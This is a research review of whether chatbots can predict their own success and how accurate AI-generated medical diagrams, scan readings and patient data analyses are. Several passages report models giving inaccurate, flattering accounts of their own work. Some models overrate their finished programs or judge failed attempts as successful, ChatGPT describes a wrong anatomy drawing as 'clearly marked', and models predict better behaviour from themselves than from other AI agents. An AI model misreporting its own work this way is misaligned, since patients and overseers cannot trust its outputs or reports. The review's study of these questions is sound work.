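A good ranking is useful even when the forecasts are too high. A chatbot that offered only the tasks it rated at 85% or more would make four offers and fulfil three of them. This 75% success rate is well above its overall rate of 40%, though still short of a 95% standard. The developer would need a record of past attempts to set the cut-off, because the chatbot's forecasts overstate its chance of success.

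### Coding tasks with money at stake

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether models can predict their own success before attempting a task. Its first experiment used 1,140 Python programming tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers warned each model in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would have serious consequences. They also switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before they reply, so that no model could solve the task before making its prediction.

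Every model was overconfident, but most distinguished their successes from their failures better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and seemed to make this distinction better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. General progress in AI therefore doesn't reliably improve models' forecasts of their own performance.

The second experiment offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined each contract. It could still see its earlier contracts and their outcomes.

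The tasks came from a pool of 271 that every model had solved and a pool of 193 that every model had failed. Each model faced 512 sequences of nine contracts, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512), so half of the contracts were solvable. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered. The design leaves out tasks that only some models solved, which may be the hardest to forecast.

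GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at recognising solvable tasks. Accepting fewer contracts at random would still have earned nothing. Its profit rose because it already ranked the tasks better than chance and now declined the ones it ranked lowest.

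All the models remained overconfident on average, even though they had just seen their own failures and had been instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the models had chosen badly or had chosen sensibly on bad information. For each amount of money *w* that a model had earned so far, they looked for a threshold *q* such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above *q* and declined the rest. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. A model at its threshold is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

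*q* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars. Solving this for each *w* gave a curve for every model, and every curve rose with money, as rational choice requires. The models were also averse to risk, which means they demanded better than even odds.

The models' choices were thus roughly rational given their forecasts, and the forecasts were the main problem. With the averages from the ten-task example, a model that forecasts an 80% chance of success expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 cents from a contract. If its true chance is 40%, it loses 20 cents on average. An instruction to offer only what the chatbot can deliver would have the same weakness, because the chatbot may overestimate what it can deliver. However, each model stated its forecast and its decision in the same line of text, which may have made the two more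 consistent.

A third experiment tested whether models' forecasts improve during a task. Ten models tried to fix 499 bugs in real software, using tools up to 70 times per bug, and gave a new forecast after each use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC rose early and later fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those that didn't.

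Letting a chatbot start a task before deciding whether to offer it may therefore not help much. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports similar evidence for long tasks, finding that established measures of uncertainty could not predict failure early on across five models.

### Results from newer models

Newer models have since replaced all those that Barkan and colleagues tested, including the latest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest recent comparison is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested three models on jobs that involve typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Each model predicted its success from the description alone, then attempted every job 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true success rate than a single attempt.

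| Model | Overconfidence, easier benchmark | Overconfidence, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, a strong open model | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B, a small model | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell further. On one job involving a login system, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

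The same models could in principle do the work first, check it, and show the user only a good result, but the small models were weaker at this too. On another job, Qwen3.5-9B judged that 31 of 32 attempts had succeeded, when only one had. *AgentTime* (2026) found similar errors when more capable models scored their own finished programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated theirs by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored its programs too high, sometimes giving marks in the mid-90s to programs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually scored its programs too low.

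Easy questions can make models underestimate their own accuracy. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their accuracy in each of 20 subjects on a multiple-choice exam. GPT-5.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by an average of 6 points. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 90% correctly but underestimated its accuracy by more than 22 points. Two of the three weakest models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, overestimated theirs by 20 and 25 points.

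GPT-5.5 can be overconfident about its programs and underconfident about exam questions. Its forecasts seem to vary less than its results do. If a developer corrected for overconfidence by lowering every forecast by a fixed amount, the chatbot could stop offering to do tasks it would easily have completed.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether feedback from users helps. Simulated users reacted to each answer, but they sometimes approved a wrong one, questioned a right one or gave no clear verdict. Of the 18 models, 15 made less accurate estimates after reading this history than without it. Barkan and colleagues' models, by contrast, had received correct verdicts. A chatbot that draws medical diagrams would more often get unreliable feedback like that in Yin and colleagues' test, since patients may approve a wrong diagram.

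The most recent result comes closest to an unprompted offer because the model chose its own tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because they had already been solved or had faulty statements.

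| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine of the remaining 87 open problems, or 10.3%, but its mean forecast was 61.7%, about 51 points too high. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and forecasting 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the others. With only nine successes, these figures are fairly uncertain.

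Two features of the experiment probably increased the overconfidence, and both have counterparts in chatbots. A model that picks the tasks it rates highest will pick some because it has overrated them. The researchers also asked for exactly 100 problems with forecasts of at least 50%. If the model could find only 40 good candidates, it had to exaggerate its forecasts for the other 60 to complete the list, and nearly half of its forecasts do fall in the lowest permitted band. An instruction to end every answer with an offer creates a similar quota.

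### Training on a record of success and failure

If models don't forecast their own success well by default, developers could train them on what they have managed to do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a prompt was enough to make models forecast well. They gave models 490 mathematics problems and asked them to choose, before solving anything, whether to attempt each problem or pass it to a stronger system. Every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models, attempted more problems than it solved, and some attempted nearly all of the problems.

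The researchers then trained six small open models to predict, before answering a question, whether it was within their ability. Each model first attempted every training question five times. A mathematics question counted as within the model's ability if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

Yang and colleagues compared imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct decision, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes a short analysis and a decision and receives +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. At first, some of the models in reinforcement learning attempted almost everything, so all their sampled decisions on a question received the same reward and provided no training signal. The researchers therefore began with questions on which a model's 16 sampled decisions differed. When they skipped this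 step, one model attempted 484 of the 490 test problems.

The table gives the mathematics results for one of the six, Qwen3-4B. The decision score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the problems the model can solve and those it can't, so a model that attempts every problem scores poorly.

| Training | Decision score | Share of mathematical ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
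| Imitating bare decisions | 0.41 | 13% |
| Imitating decisions with its own explanations | 0.65 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Training the six models to imitate bare decisions left them with an average of 34% of their original ability in mathematics and 20% in science. This also defeated the purpose of the training, because the labels described what the models could do before their abilities changed. Reinforcement learning kept ability at about its original level in both subjects.

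The skill carried over from science to programming to some extent. After Qwen3-4B was trained on science questions alone, its decision score on 722 programming problems rose from 0.41 to 0.63, with no loss of programming ability. The trained models' decisions also reflected more than the general difficulty of the problems. When Yang and colleagues controlled for how often a different small model solved each problem, the decisions still correlated modestly with the trained models' own success rates, at 0.22 to 0.32.

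This is the best evidence that training can improve self-assessment without obviously reducing ability, but a developer would have to change the standard before using the method for medical offers. The mathematics rule counts a task as within a model's ability if at least one of five attempts is right. A model that succeeds only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of meeting that standard (1 − 0.7⁵), but a patient usually sees only one diagram. Requiring three correct attempts out of five worked about as well in mathematics, so a stricter rule seems possible.

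Grading would be a bigger obstacle. A computer could mark all 11,300 answers in the mathematics training (five attempts at each of 2,260 questions), but someone with medical knowledge would have to mark the diagrams. The trained models were also small, and the study doesn't show that the method works on the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

### Whether a model's self-description is about itself

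A model can correctly predict its own performance without any self-knowledge. If it was trained on a lot of text about AI, it could predict that it will struggle with a long calculation simply because AI systems often do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking the same question about different subjects.

Researchers took nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and asked models from six developers to predict their own results under various conditions. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.04 when models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. When the researchers instead asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave,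 it was 0.28, which is not significantly different. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did at least as well, at 0.35.

The larger, newer models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. Asking a model about itself did consistently make its answers more flattering. Models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, and better results on a test of ability.

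Most of the nine tests concern conduct, such as lying under pressure, and have little to do with offers. The test of ability is more relevant, but there was little for each model to know about itself in particular, because largely the same subjects were hard for all of them. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their results at 0.43, and their predictions about AI agents in general at 0.40. The average of other models' measured results correlated at 0.83. Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot can do something would therefore learn more from the test results of similar models than from asking the chatbot.

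Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Yang and colleagues had the same problem with imitation training. They got more encouraging results with reinforcement learning, but those results concern whether a model can solve a particular problem, a narrower question than how it tends to behave.

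A model could base its offers on what chatbots can typically do, so it may offer to make images even in a text-only deployment. This explanation seems to be untested, but it fits the finding that models often fail to detect that a tool is missing.

Broader tests of self-awareness add less evidence on this question than their names suggest. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities, and 36 people on a smaller set. The best model slightly outscored the human groups overall, but most models fell well below them in metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and self-awareness. However, in the part about the limits of a model's knowledge, models report whether they know how to solve a problem after they have already answered it. The models are also older, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the newest.

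### From forecasts to offers

None of these experiments measured offers, and their results might not carry over to them, partly because most of the tasks were ones a computer could mark. Yang and colleagues' science test included 144 questions on health, but choosing the right answer from a list is a different skill from drawing a valve. An AUROC of 0.7 on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about diagrams.

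Overreaching offers may be much less common than an overconfidence of 40 points would suggest. Researchers tend to choose tasks that models often fail, because easy ones reveal little, but a chatbot can offer to do something easy. Many of the offers that people have reported, such as explaining a topic further, need only more text. Overreaching offers are probably concentrated among the more ambitious proposals, such as pictures, charts and calculations.

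A more basic difference is that the researchers asked for a forecast. Their prompts told the model to consider its chances, and some warned it about the consequences of failure. In ordinary use, a chatbot gets no such prompt before it writes "Would you like a diagram?" It may make the offer out of habit, without estimating whether it can draw one. If so, a model that forecasts its success well when asked could still offer things it can't reliably produce.

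The evidence on whether models act on what they can report is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions closely followed their forecasts, but the models had to state both together. In *From Knowing to Acting*, models named the tools they needed in one test and did the tasks in another. GPT-5.5 often used tools it had correctly judged unnecessary. An ordinary conversation is more like the second study, because the model makes the offer without first stating its chances of success.

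A fairly simple experiment could largely settle whether a chatbot can predict which of its offers it will fail to deliver. Researchers could collect offers that the chatbot made unprompted, ask the same model in a new conversation how likely it was to deliver each one in that deployment, and then accept the offers and grade the results. If the model gave low odds to the offers that failed, it would already have useful knowledge that it wasn't applying, and a check before each offer might be enough. If it gave them high odds, the developer would have to rely on measured success rates instead.

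## Checking the medical diagrams and analyses that chatbots produce

Researchers have measured success rates for some of the outputs a medical chatbot might offer. The image generators of 2023 and 2024 usually got anatomical diagrams wrong. The best generator of late 2025 drew about three quarters of exam-style biology diagrams correctly, but it rarely produced an imitation scan that radiologists would use for teaching. Chatbots also misread real scans, sometimes badly, and a chart of a patient's own results can mislead even when all its numbers are correct.

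The researchers requested all of these outputs themselves, so they measured what a user would get after accepting a chatbot's offer. They did not measure how often a chatbot would have made the offer.

### From declining to draw to drawing badly

Totlis, Natsis and colleagues (2023), in *The potential role of ChatGPT and artificial intelligence in anatomy education*, interviewed a May 2023 version of ChatGPT about teaching anatomy. When they asked for anatomical illustrations, ChatGPT replied that it worked only with text and could not make any. It offered to describe structures instead and recommended atlases and textbooks. When they later asked how it could help students more, it listed the ability to draw diagrams as the first improvement.

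By 2024, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to its image generator, DALL-E. Saluja and Tigga (2024) asked ChatGPT 34 questions for *Capabilities and Limitations of ChatGPT in Anatomy Education*. In its first answer, ChatGPT listed anatomical images and diagrams among the things it could provide. The researchers then requested drawings of a long bone with its blood supply, of muscle tissue, and of the pons (part of the brainstem) in cross-section. ChatGPT produced all of them, but all were incorrect. It described its drawing of the pons as "clearly marked to show the relevant anatomical features". When Saluja and Tigga asked how to get accurate answers from it, its suggestions included requesting diagrams.

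ChatGPT therefore could not draw a diagram in 2023, and a year later it could draw one, but not reliably. An offer to draw one would have been overreaching in both years. This would have been harder to recognise in 2024, because a student would have received a wrong picture and an assurance that its labels were clear. ChatGPT's tip about requesting diagrams comes close to such an offer, although it was answering a question.

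### How diagrams go wrong

A diagram can omit a structure, invent one or put one in the wrong place. Its labels can be misspelled or point to the wrong thing. Several of these errors often occur together.

In September 2024, Shamith, Kothari and colleagues asked ChatGPT, in words that a patient might use, for a picture of a human foot with the bones labelled (*Exploring the Boundaries of AI*, 2025). The drawing was detailed and attractive, but several bones were missing, including those of the fourth toe. ChatGPT also misspelled anatomical terms and misplaced labels. This was a single drawing, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

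In *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, Moin, Nasir and colleagues (2024) asked DALL-E 3 and a specialised medical illustration tool to show the steps of four kinds of corneal transplant. Four reviewers scored the final images alongside the research team's own drawings. The human drawings earned 97.1% of the available points, the specialised tool 37.5% and DALL-E 3 29.2%.

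Every AI image contained extra irises or an extra eye inside the eye. In one kind of transplant, the surgeon uses a "bubble" technique to separate layers of the cornea with air. The generators drew bubbles inside the eye, apparently based on the word rather than the procedure. The reviewers scored only 12 AI images, but the gap is so large that a bigger sample would probably not have closed it.

The study most relevant to the heart valve patient's diagram is *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education* (Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six generators for labelled images of five hand operations, to be used "as a visual aid for patient education". Each generator drew each operation 50 times, and only three of the 1,500 images contained no invented anatomy.

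That result sounds slightly worse than it is. Some images no longer resembled a hand, but others had only an extra blood vessel or bone fragment that didn't distract from the rest. DALL-E averaged 0.96 out of 2 for avoiding invented anatomy, where 1 means the image had some invented structures that weren't distracting. It also had the highest average for anatomical accuracy, but only 0.80 out of 2. On that scale, 1 means the important structures are present but in the wrong positions, which is a serious fault in a picture of an operation.

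| Error | Example | Would a patient notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing structure | No bones in the fourth toe (Shamith and colleagues) | Perhaps, in a familiar part of the body |
| Invented structure | A second eye inside an eye (Moin and colleagues) | Yes, but not if it is a small blood vessel |
| Wrong position | What looked like corneal cells deep inside the eye (Moin and colleagues) | Probably not |
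| Misspelled or illegible label | Blurred captions (Moin and colleagues) | Often |
| Label on the wrong structure | Misplaced names of foot bones (Shamith and colleagues) | Probably not |

The most alarming figures come from a 2024 study by Temsah and colleagues, one of 15 direct tests of AI-generated medical images that Wang, Song and colleagues review in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (2026). Temsah's team used DALL-E 3 to make 110 images of normal hearts and hearts with congenital disease. Thirty-three health professionals judged 80.8% of the images anatomically incorrect or fabricated, found wrong text in 85.2% and considered 78.1% unusable for medical education.

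These percentages probably count the 3,630 individual ratings, because no whole number of images out of 110 comes to 80.8%. Hearts with congenital disease are also hard to draw. Other studies in the review suggest that generators do better on simple, symmetrical subjects. In one, they could show the facial signs of an underactive thyroid, which affect both sides of the face, but their pictures of Horner syndrome, which affects one side, needed correction by hand. In a 2026 test listed in the review's table, accuracy fell as structures became more complex, but the test covered only 12 images.

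### Why a wrong diagram can look professional

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image fits the request. They learn to do this from a very large number of captioned pictures. Clean outlines, soft shading and a white background appear in thousands of medical illustrations, so a model has many examples to learn them from. The exact position of a coronary artery beside the aortic valve is a small detail that varies with the angle of view, and the model can get it wrong without making the picture look less like an illustration.

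In *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka (2026), who teach anatomy, similarly argue that current generators combine visual patterns without understanding how structures fit together in three dimensions or what they do. A human illustrator also decides which structures to emphasise and which to fade, based on what the reader needs to learn. Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka think better anatomical data could overcome these limits, and point out that people once thought purposeful writing was beyond AI too. Their paper is an opinion article, and much of the evidence it cites comes from older generators.

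Older image generators have trouble with text because many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which makes the fine lines of small letters hard to reproduce. As a result, a generator can draw a convincing heart but misspell "aorta".

The experiments suggest that patients can tell almost nothing about a diagram's accuracy from how polished it looks. In the hand surgery study, DALL-E, DeepSeek, Gemini and Midjourney all averaged at least 1.99 out of 2 for detail and clarity, but none averaged more than 0.80 for accuracy. Moin and colleagues found a similar pattern. DALL-E 3 scored 2.19 out of 3 for detail and clarity, not far below the 2.75 for human drawings, but it scored 0.38 for anatomical accuracy, compared with 2.94 for the human drawings.

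A chatbot could try to check a diagram before showing it. When Moin and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o the images and the scoring rules, it gave every AI illustration 10 out of 15 and the human drawings full marks. Human reviewers gave the AI illustrations much lower scores, averaging 4.38 for DALL-E 3 and 5.63 for the specialised tool. ChatGPT-4o's scores therefore separated the good images from the bad ones, but were too high for the bad ones. As with forecasts of success, such scores could still be useful with a cut-off based on past results. A pass mark of 12 would have rejected every AI image in this small set.

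### What newer image generators get right

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of progress since those studies. It tested image generators on 1,000 drawing tasks in the style of university exams, covering ten subjects. The tasks average about seven scoring points each, such as whether a molecule has the right number of carbon atoms. GPT-5 compared each drawing with a correct one, checked the points, and rated the spelling, readability and internal consistency.

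The strict score is the share of drawings that get every scoring point right and earn the top rating on the other three measures. The relaxed score gives partial credit, with 70% of the weight on the scoring points and 10% on each of the other measures. If a drawing misses one of seven equally weighted points and is otherwise perfect, its relaxed score is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 = 0.9. Its strict score is zero, which is more relevant to a patient who can't tell which point is wrong.

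| Generator | Biology, strict | Biology, relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 56.4% | 91.9% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.6% | 95.9% |

OpenAI's score on the strict test more than doubled from one version to the next, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored even higher. The two leading generators also had nearly perfect spelling. But about a quarter of Nano Banana Pro's biology drawings failed the strict test, so even the best generator fell well short of a 95% standard.

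The strict scores are less certain than the relaxed ones. Five experts marked 250 of GPT-Image-1's drawings, and GPT-5's scores for correctness differed from theirs by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single scoring point is typically worth about 0.14, so a disagreement over one point could easily change whether a drawing passes.

The tasks may also have been easier than producing a diagram that a chatbot has offered, because the instructions averaged 75 words and spelled out what to draw. A patient who replies only "yes, please" leaves the chatbot to decide which parts of the valve to include and how to show them. And the biology tasks weren't specifically medical.

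Accuracy depends heavily on the generator. FLUX.2 dev and Qwen-Image-2512, which anyone can download and run, scored 3.8% and 1.3% on the strict biology test. A hospital that ran one of them on its own computers to protect patients' privacy could not assume that Nano Banana Pro's results would apply.

More recent scores on scientific illustrations suggest slower progress. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2 averaged 0.66 for following instructions, up from 0.60 for GPT Image 1.5, and 0.70 for precision, up from 0.69. All nine generators did much worse on "reasoning enrichment", where GPT Image 2 led with 0.33. The name suggests that this measures what a generator can add beyond the instructions. If so, it is especially relevant to a patient who accepts a chatbot's offer without specifying anything.

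Imitation scans are still much harder for chatbots to produce. *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* (Reith, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which used Nano Banana Pro, on scans of children's brains, necks and spines. Each chatbot drew five images for each of 22 scenarios, such as a skull fracture or early swelling of the brain. Eight paediatric radiologists then judged whether each image was accurate enough for teaching.

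Only 19 of the 220 images (8.6%) won approval from more than half of the radiologists. GPT-5 produced 14 of these and Gemini five. It is unclear whether this difference is statistically significant, because the article's abstract gives a *P* value of 0.031 and its results section gives 0.052, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Some of Gemini's images had rib-like structures around the brain. All five of Gemini's images were the right type of scan in only two scenarios.

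Nano Banana Pro led on biology drawings but had a success rate below 5% on scans. An exam drawing can be schematic, while a scan has to show every tissue convincingly. Success on one kind of medical picture is therefore weak evidence about another. A chatbot that draws a good diagram of a valve might still fail if it offered to show the valve on a CT scan.

Even within one kind of picture, reliability depended heavily on the subject. All 14 of GPT-5's approved images came from six scenarios. Nearly half of its 30 images in those scenarios passed, and none of the other 80 did. Results also varied between attempts at the same scenario, and the radiologists strongly agreed on all five of GPT-5's images in only one scenario.

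The DALL-E 3 figures should not be used as estimates for a chatbot in December 2026. The 85.2% figure for wrong text is probably the most outdated, since the best generators now spell nearly perfectly. Anatomical errors in diagrams have become less common but haven't disappeared. Better spelling could make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a misspelled label is one of the few warnings a patient can recognise. The old figures are still evidence that a chatbot can gain a feature well before that feature is fit for medical use.

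### Drawing with code

A chatbot can draw a diagram without an image generator by writing and running a short program that places lines, shapes and words at chosen coordinates. The program prints each label exactly as written, so drawing the diagram cannot change "aorta" to "arota".

*CAGE* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 400 school diagrams in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each request listed the required labels, and software read the text in the finished picture and counted how many of them appeared. People with experience in educational publishing or teaching design rated a sample for visual appeal.

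| Method | Labels spelled exactly right | Visual appeal, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing code | 97.2% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 writing code | 95.6% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o's image generator | 73.8% | 4.2 |
| DALL-E 3 | 64.3% | 4.0 |

These percentages are per label. If a diagram has eight labels and errors are independent, GPT-4o's code would spell every label correctly about 80% of the time, and its image generator about 9% of the time. The 9% figure is out of date because newer generators spell much better.

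The test also counted a label as correct if it appeared anywhere in the picture, so a diagram could score 100% with "aorta" written on the left ventricle. Kukreja and colleagues' argument that code also guarantees a correct structure doesn't follow, because the program puts each label where the model specifies, and the model can specify the wrong place. The curved, overlapping parts of an aortic valve are probably harder to specify as coordinates than the boxes and arrows of a flowchart.

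*TikZilla* (2026) reports that GPT-5's code for complex scientific figures in TikZ, a language for drawing in scientific documents, frequently failed to run. Often this was because the code used commands that don't exist or omitted a necessary component. These failures are obvious because the software returns an error message, and the chatbot can then try again or admit that it has no diagram, but a misplaced label produces no such message. An early version of the TikZilla model, which its developers trained specifically to write TikZ code, also misplaced labels and arrows.

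The two methods can work together. In Kukreja and colleagues' proposed system, a language model first writes code to draw the diagram. An image generator then adds colour and texture while following the outlines, and software puts the original labels back. This kept 92.4% of labels exact and raised the visual appeal score to 3.9 out of 5. But the generator keeps the code's layout, so if the code put the valve in the wrong part of the heart, the error would remain in the finished picture. Kawalec-Rutkowska and Simka suggest starting from a verified three-dimensional atlas instead, and using AI only to choose the style, angle and lighting. That would address the accuracy of the anatomy, which spelling tests don't measure.

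### Readings of scans and photographs

A chatbot might also offer to explain a scan if the user uploads it. Kamgaing Wappi, Cheng and colleagues tested this from a parent's point of view in *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026). Children with cerebral palsy need regular hip X-rays because the thigh bone can gradually move out of its socket. The researchers used 15 such X-rays and wrote nine questions a parent might ask, such as whether to be concerned and what kind of surgery the child might need.

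The researchers asked seven of the questions about each of 13 X-rays taken before surgery, and the other two about each of two X-rays taken after surgery. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave 95 answers, which the researchers compared with the surgeon's notes. They collected the answers in January and February 2026, when newer models were available.

Claude reported hip replacements on both sides in five X-rays that showed none. Gemini described metal surgical clips in an X-ray that showed no metal. The researchers suspect that the models were trained mainly on X-rays of adults, in whom artificial hips are common. They do not report an overall accuracy rate, so the study shows that serious misreadings happen but not how often.

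The models gave relevant but generic advice about treatment. They tended to list the same range of possible operations regardless of how severe the problem in the X-ray was. Surgeons measure the percentage of the head of the thigh bone that lies outside the socket to help decide on treatment, but the models neither measured it nor applied the thresholds. A parent who had accepted an offer to explain "your child's X-ray" would therefore have received mostly general information about hip surgery.

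Many answers also asked for more information, such as whether the child could walk. Gemini did this in 98% of its answers, and Claude and GPT-4o in about 61%. Asking implies that the chatbot would give better advice if it had the information. The researchers did not test this, because they started a new chat for each combination of X-ray and question.

Simpler tests suggest that the models had trouble identifying what was in a picture. Shamith and colleagues gave ChatGPT two drawings and an X-ray of a foot, with numbers or letters marking the structures. It correctly named 3 of 11 structures in the first drawing (27%), 4 of 7 in the second (57%) and none of 19 in the X-ray. Its X-ray answers ran in order from the heel to the toes, whatever the numbers pointed to, so it seems to have recited a list of foot bones instead of reading the image. The list would have looked sensible to someone who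 did not know the bones.

Hyeamang, Sekhar and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a wider set of unlabelled anatomy images in *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research*. Each model answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT-4o was better at repeating its correct answers when asked again. Asking twice may therefore expose some errors, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

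Chatbots can do much worse with unfamiliar anatomy. According to *Comparative Morphometric and Structural Analysis of the Ovine Brain*, ChatGPT misidentified 33 of 41 structures in a sheep's brain. The article's claim that random labelling would have made fewer errors is wrong, because randomly matching 41 names to 41 structures would get only about one right on average. ChatGPT did better than chance, but not nearly well enough to be useful.

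Newer models have done better on an easier test, exam questions that include images. *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* describes a study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 412 questions from a training exam for orthopaedic surgeons. Both scored higher overall than the published averages for surgeons in their fifth year of training.

| Model | Text-only questions | Questions with images |
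|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.8% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2% | 74.2% |

Part of the drop may be due to harder questions rather than trouble with the images. The scores also overstate how well the models read images, because the written part of a question describes the patient and can give away the answer. A patient who uploads a scan and asks what it shows provides far fewer clues. Good exam results are therefore not enough to justify offering to interpret someone's scan. We also cannot infer from the failures of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 how often the newest models would make the same errors.

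### Calculations and charts from a patient's own data

A chatbot's results on diagrams and scans are a poor guide to how well it can analyse laboratory or wearable data. To chart blood results, it has to copy the values, match them with the right dates and units, choose a calculation, draw the chart and explain it. An error at any step can spoil the result, and the finished chart may not show where it happened.

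A chatbot can introduce errors just by copying test results. Suppose the heart valve patient uploads a photograph of 20 results, and the chatbot reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it will copy all 20 correctly in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). A misplaced decimal point could turn an INR of 2.5 into 25, which he would probably question, but a 2.8 misread as 2.3 would look normal.

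A chatbot can also produce a misleading chart by mixing units. Some laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and others in millimoles per litre, and 100 mg/dL is about 5.6 mmol/L. If a patient has results in both units and the chatbot plots the numbers on one axis without converting them, his glucose will appear to rise or fall sharply between tests. Checking each number against his reports would not reveal the error, because the numbers would all match.

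The choice of calculation can matter even when the data are perfect. For example, a patient with three INR results might ask how well his blood thinner has kept his INR between 2 and 3.

| Day | INR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 2.5 |

Two of the three results are within the range, so one answer is 67%. Doctors often estimate the share of time in range instead, by assuming the INR changes steadily between tests. On that assumption, his INR rose above 3 on day 5 and fell back to 3 on day 25, so he was in range for 20 of the 40 days, or 50%. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. If the chatbot used one this month and the other next month, he might think his control had changed when only the method had.

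Wearable data can also have missing measurements. Suppose a man recovering from heart surgery has a watch that records 3,500 steps on each of six days and zero on the seventh, when he left it on the charger. His daily average is 3,000 if the zero is counted and 3,500 if it is left out. He might take the lower number as a sign that his recovery was slowing. In a good analysis, the chatbot would ask about the missing day, or at least mention it.

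How an image is made matters more for charts than for most pictures, because charts convey data through the heights of bars and the positions of points. Charting software calculates these from the data, while an image generator only has to produce something that looks like a chart. In *GenExam*, Nano Banana Pro met the strict standard on 55.6% of mathematics drawings and GPT-Image-1.5 on 26.5%, well below their scores in biology. A chatbot that has an image generator but no charting software should therefore probably not offer to chart a patient's results.

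Running the same analysis several times can reveal some of these faults. If five attempts on identical data give three different averages, at least some of the attempts used different methods or misread values, and the patient should not rely on whichever average he happens to see. Five identical answers are more reassuring, but all five attempts could have made the same mistake, such as counting the day when his watch was on the charger.

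## Finding out how users judge an offer

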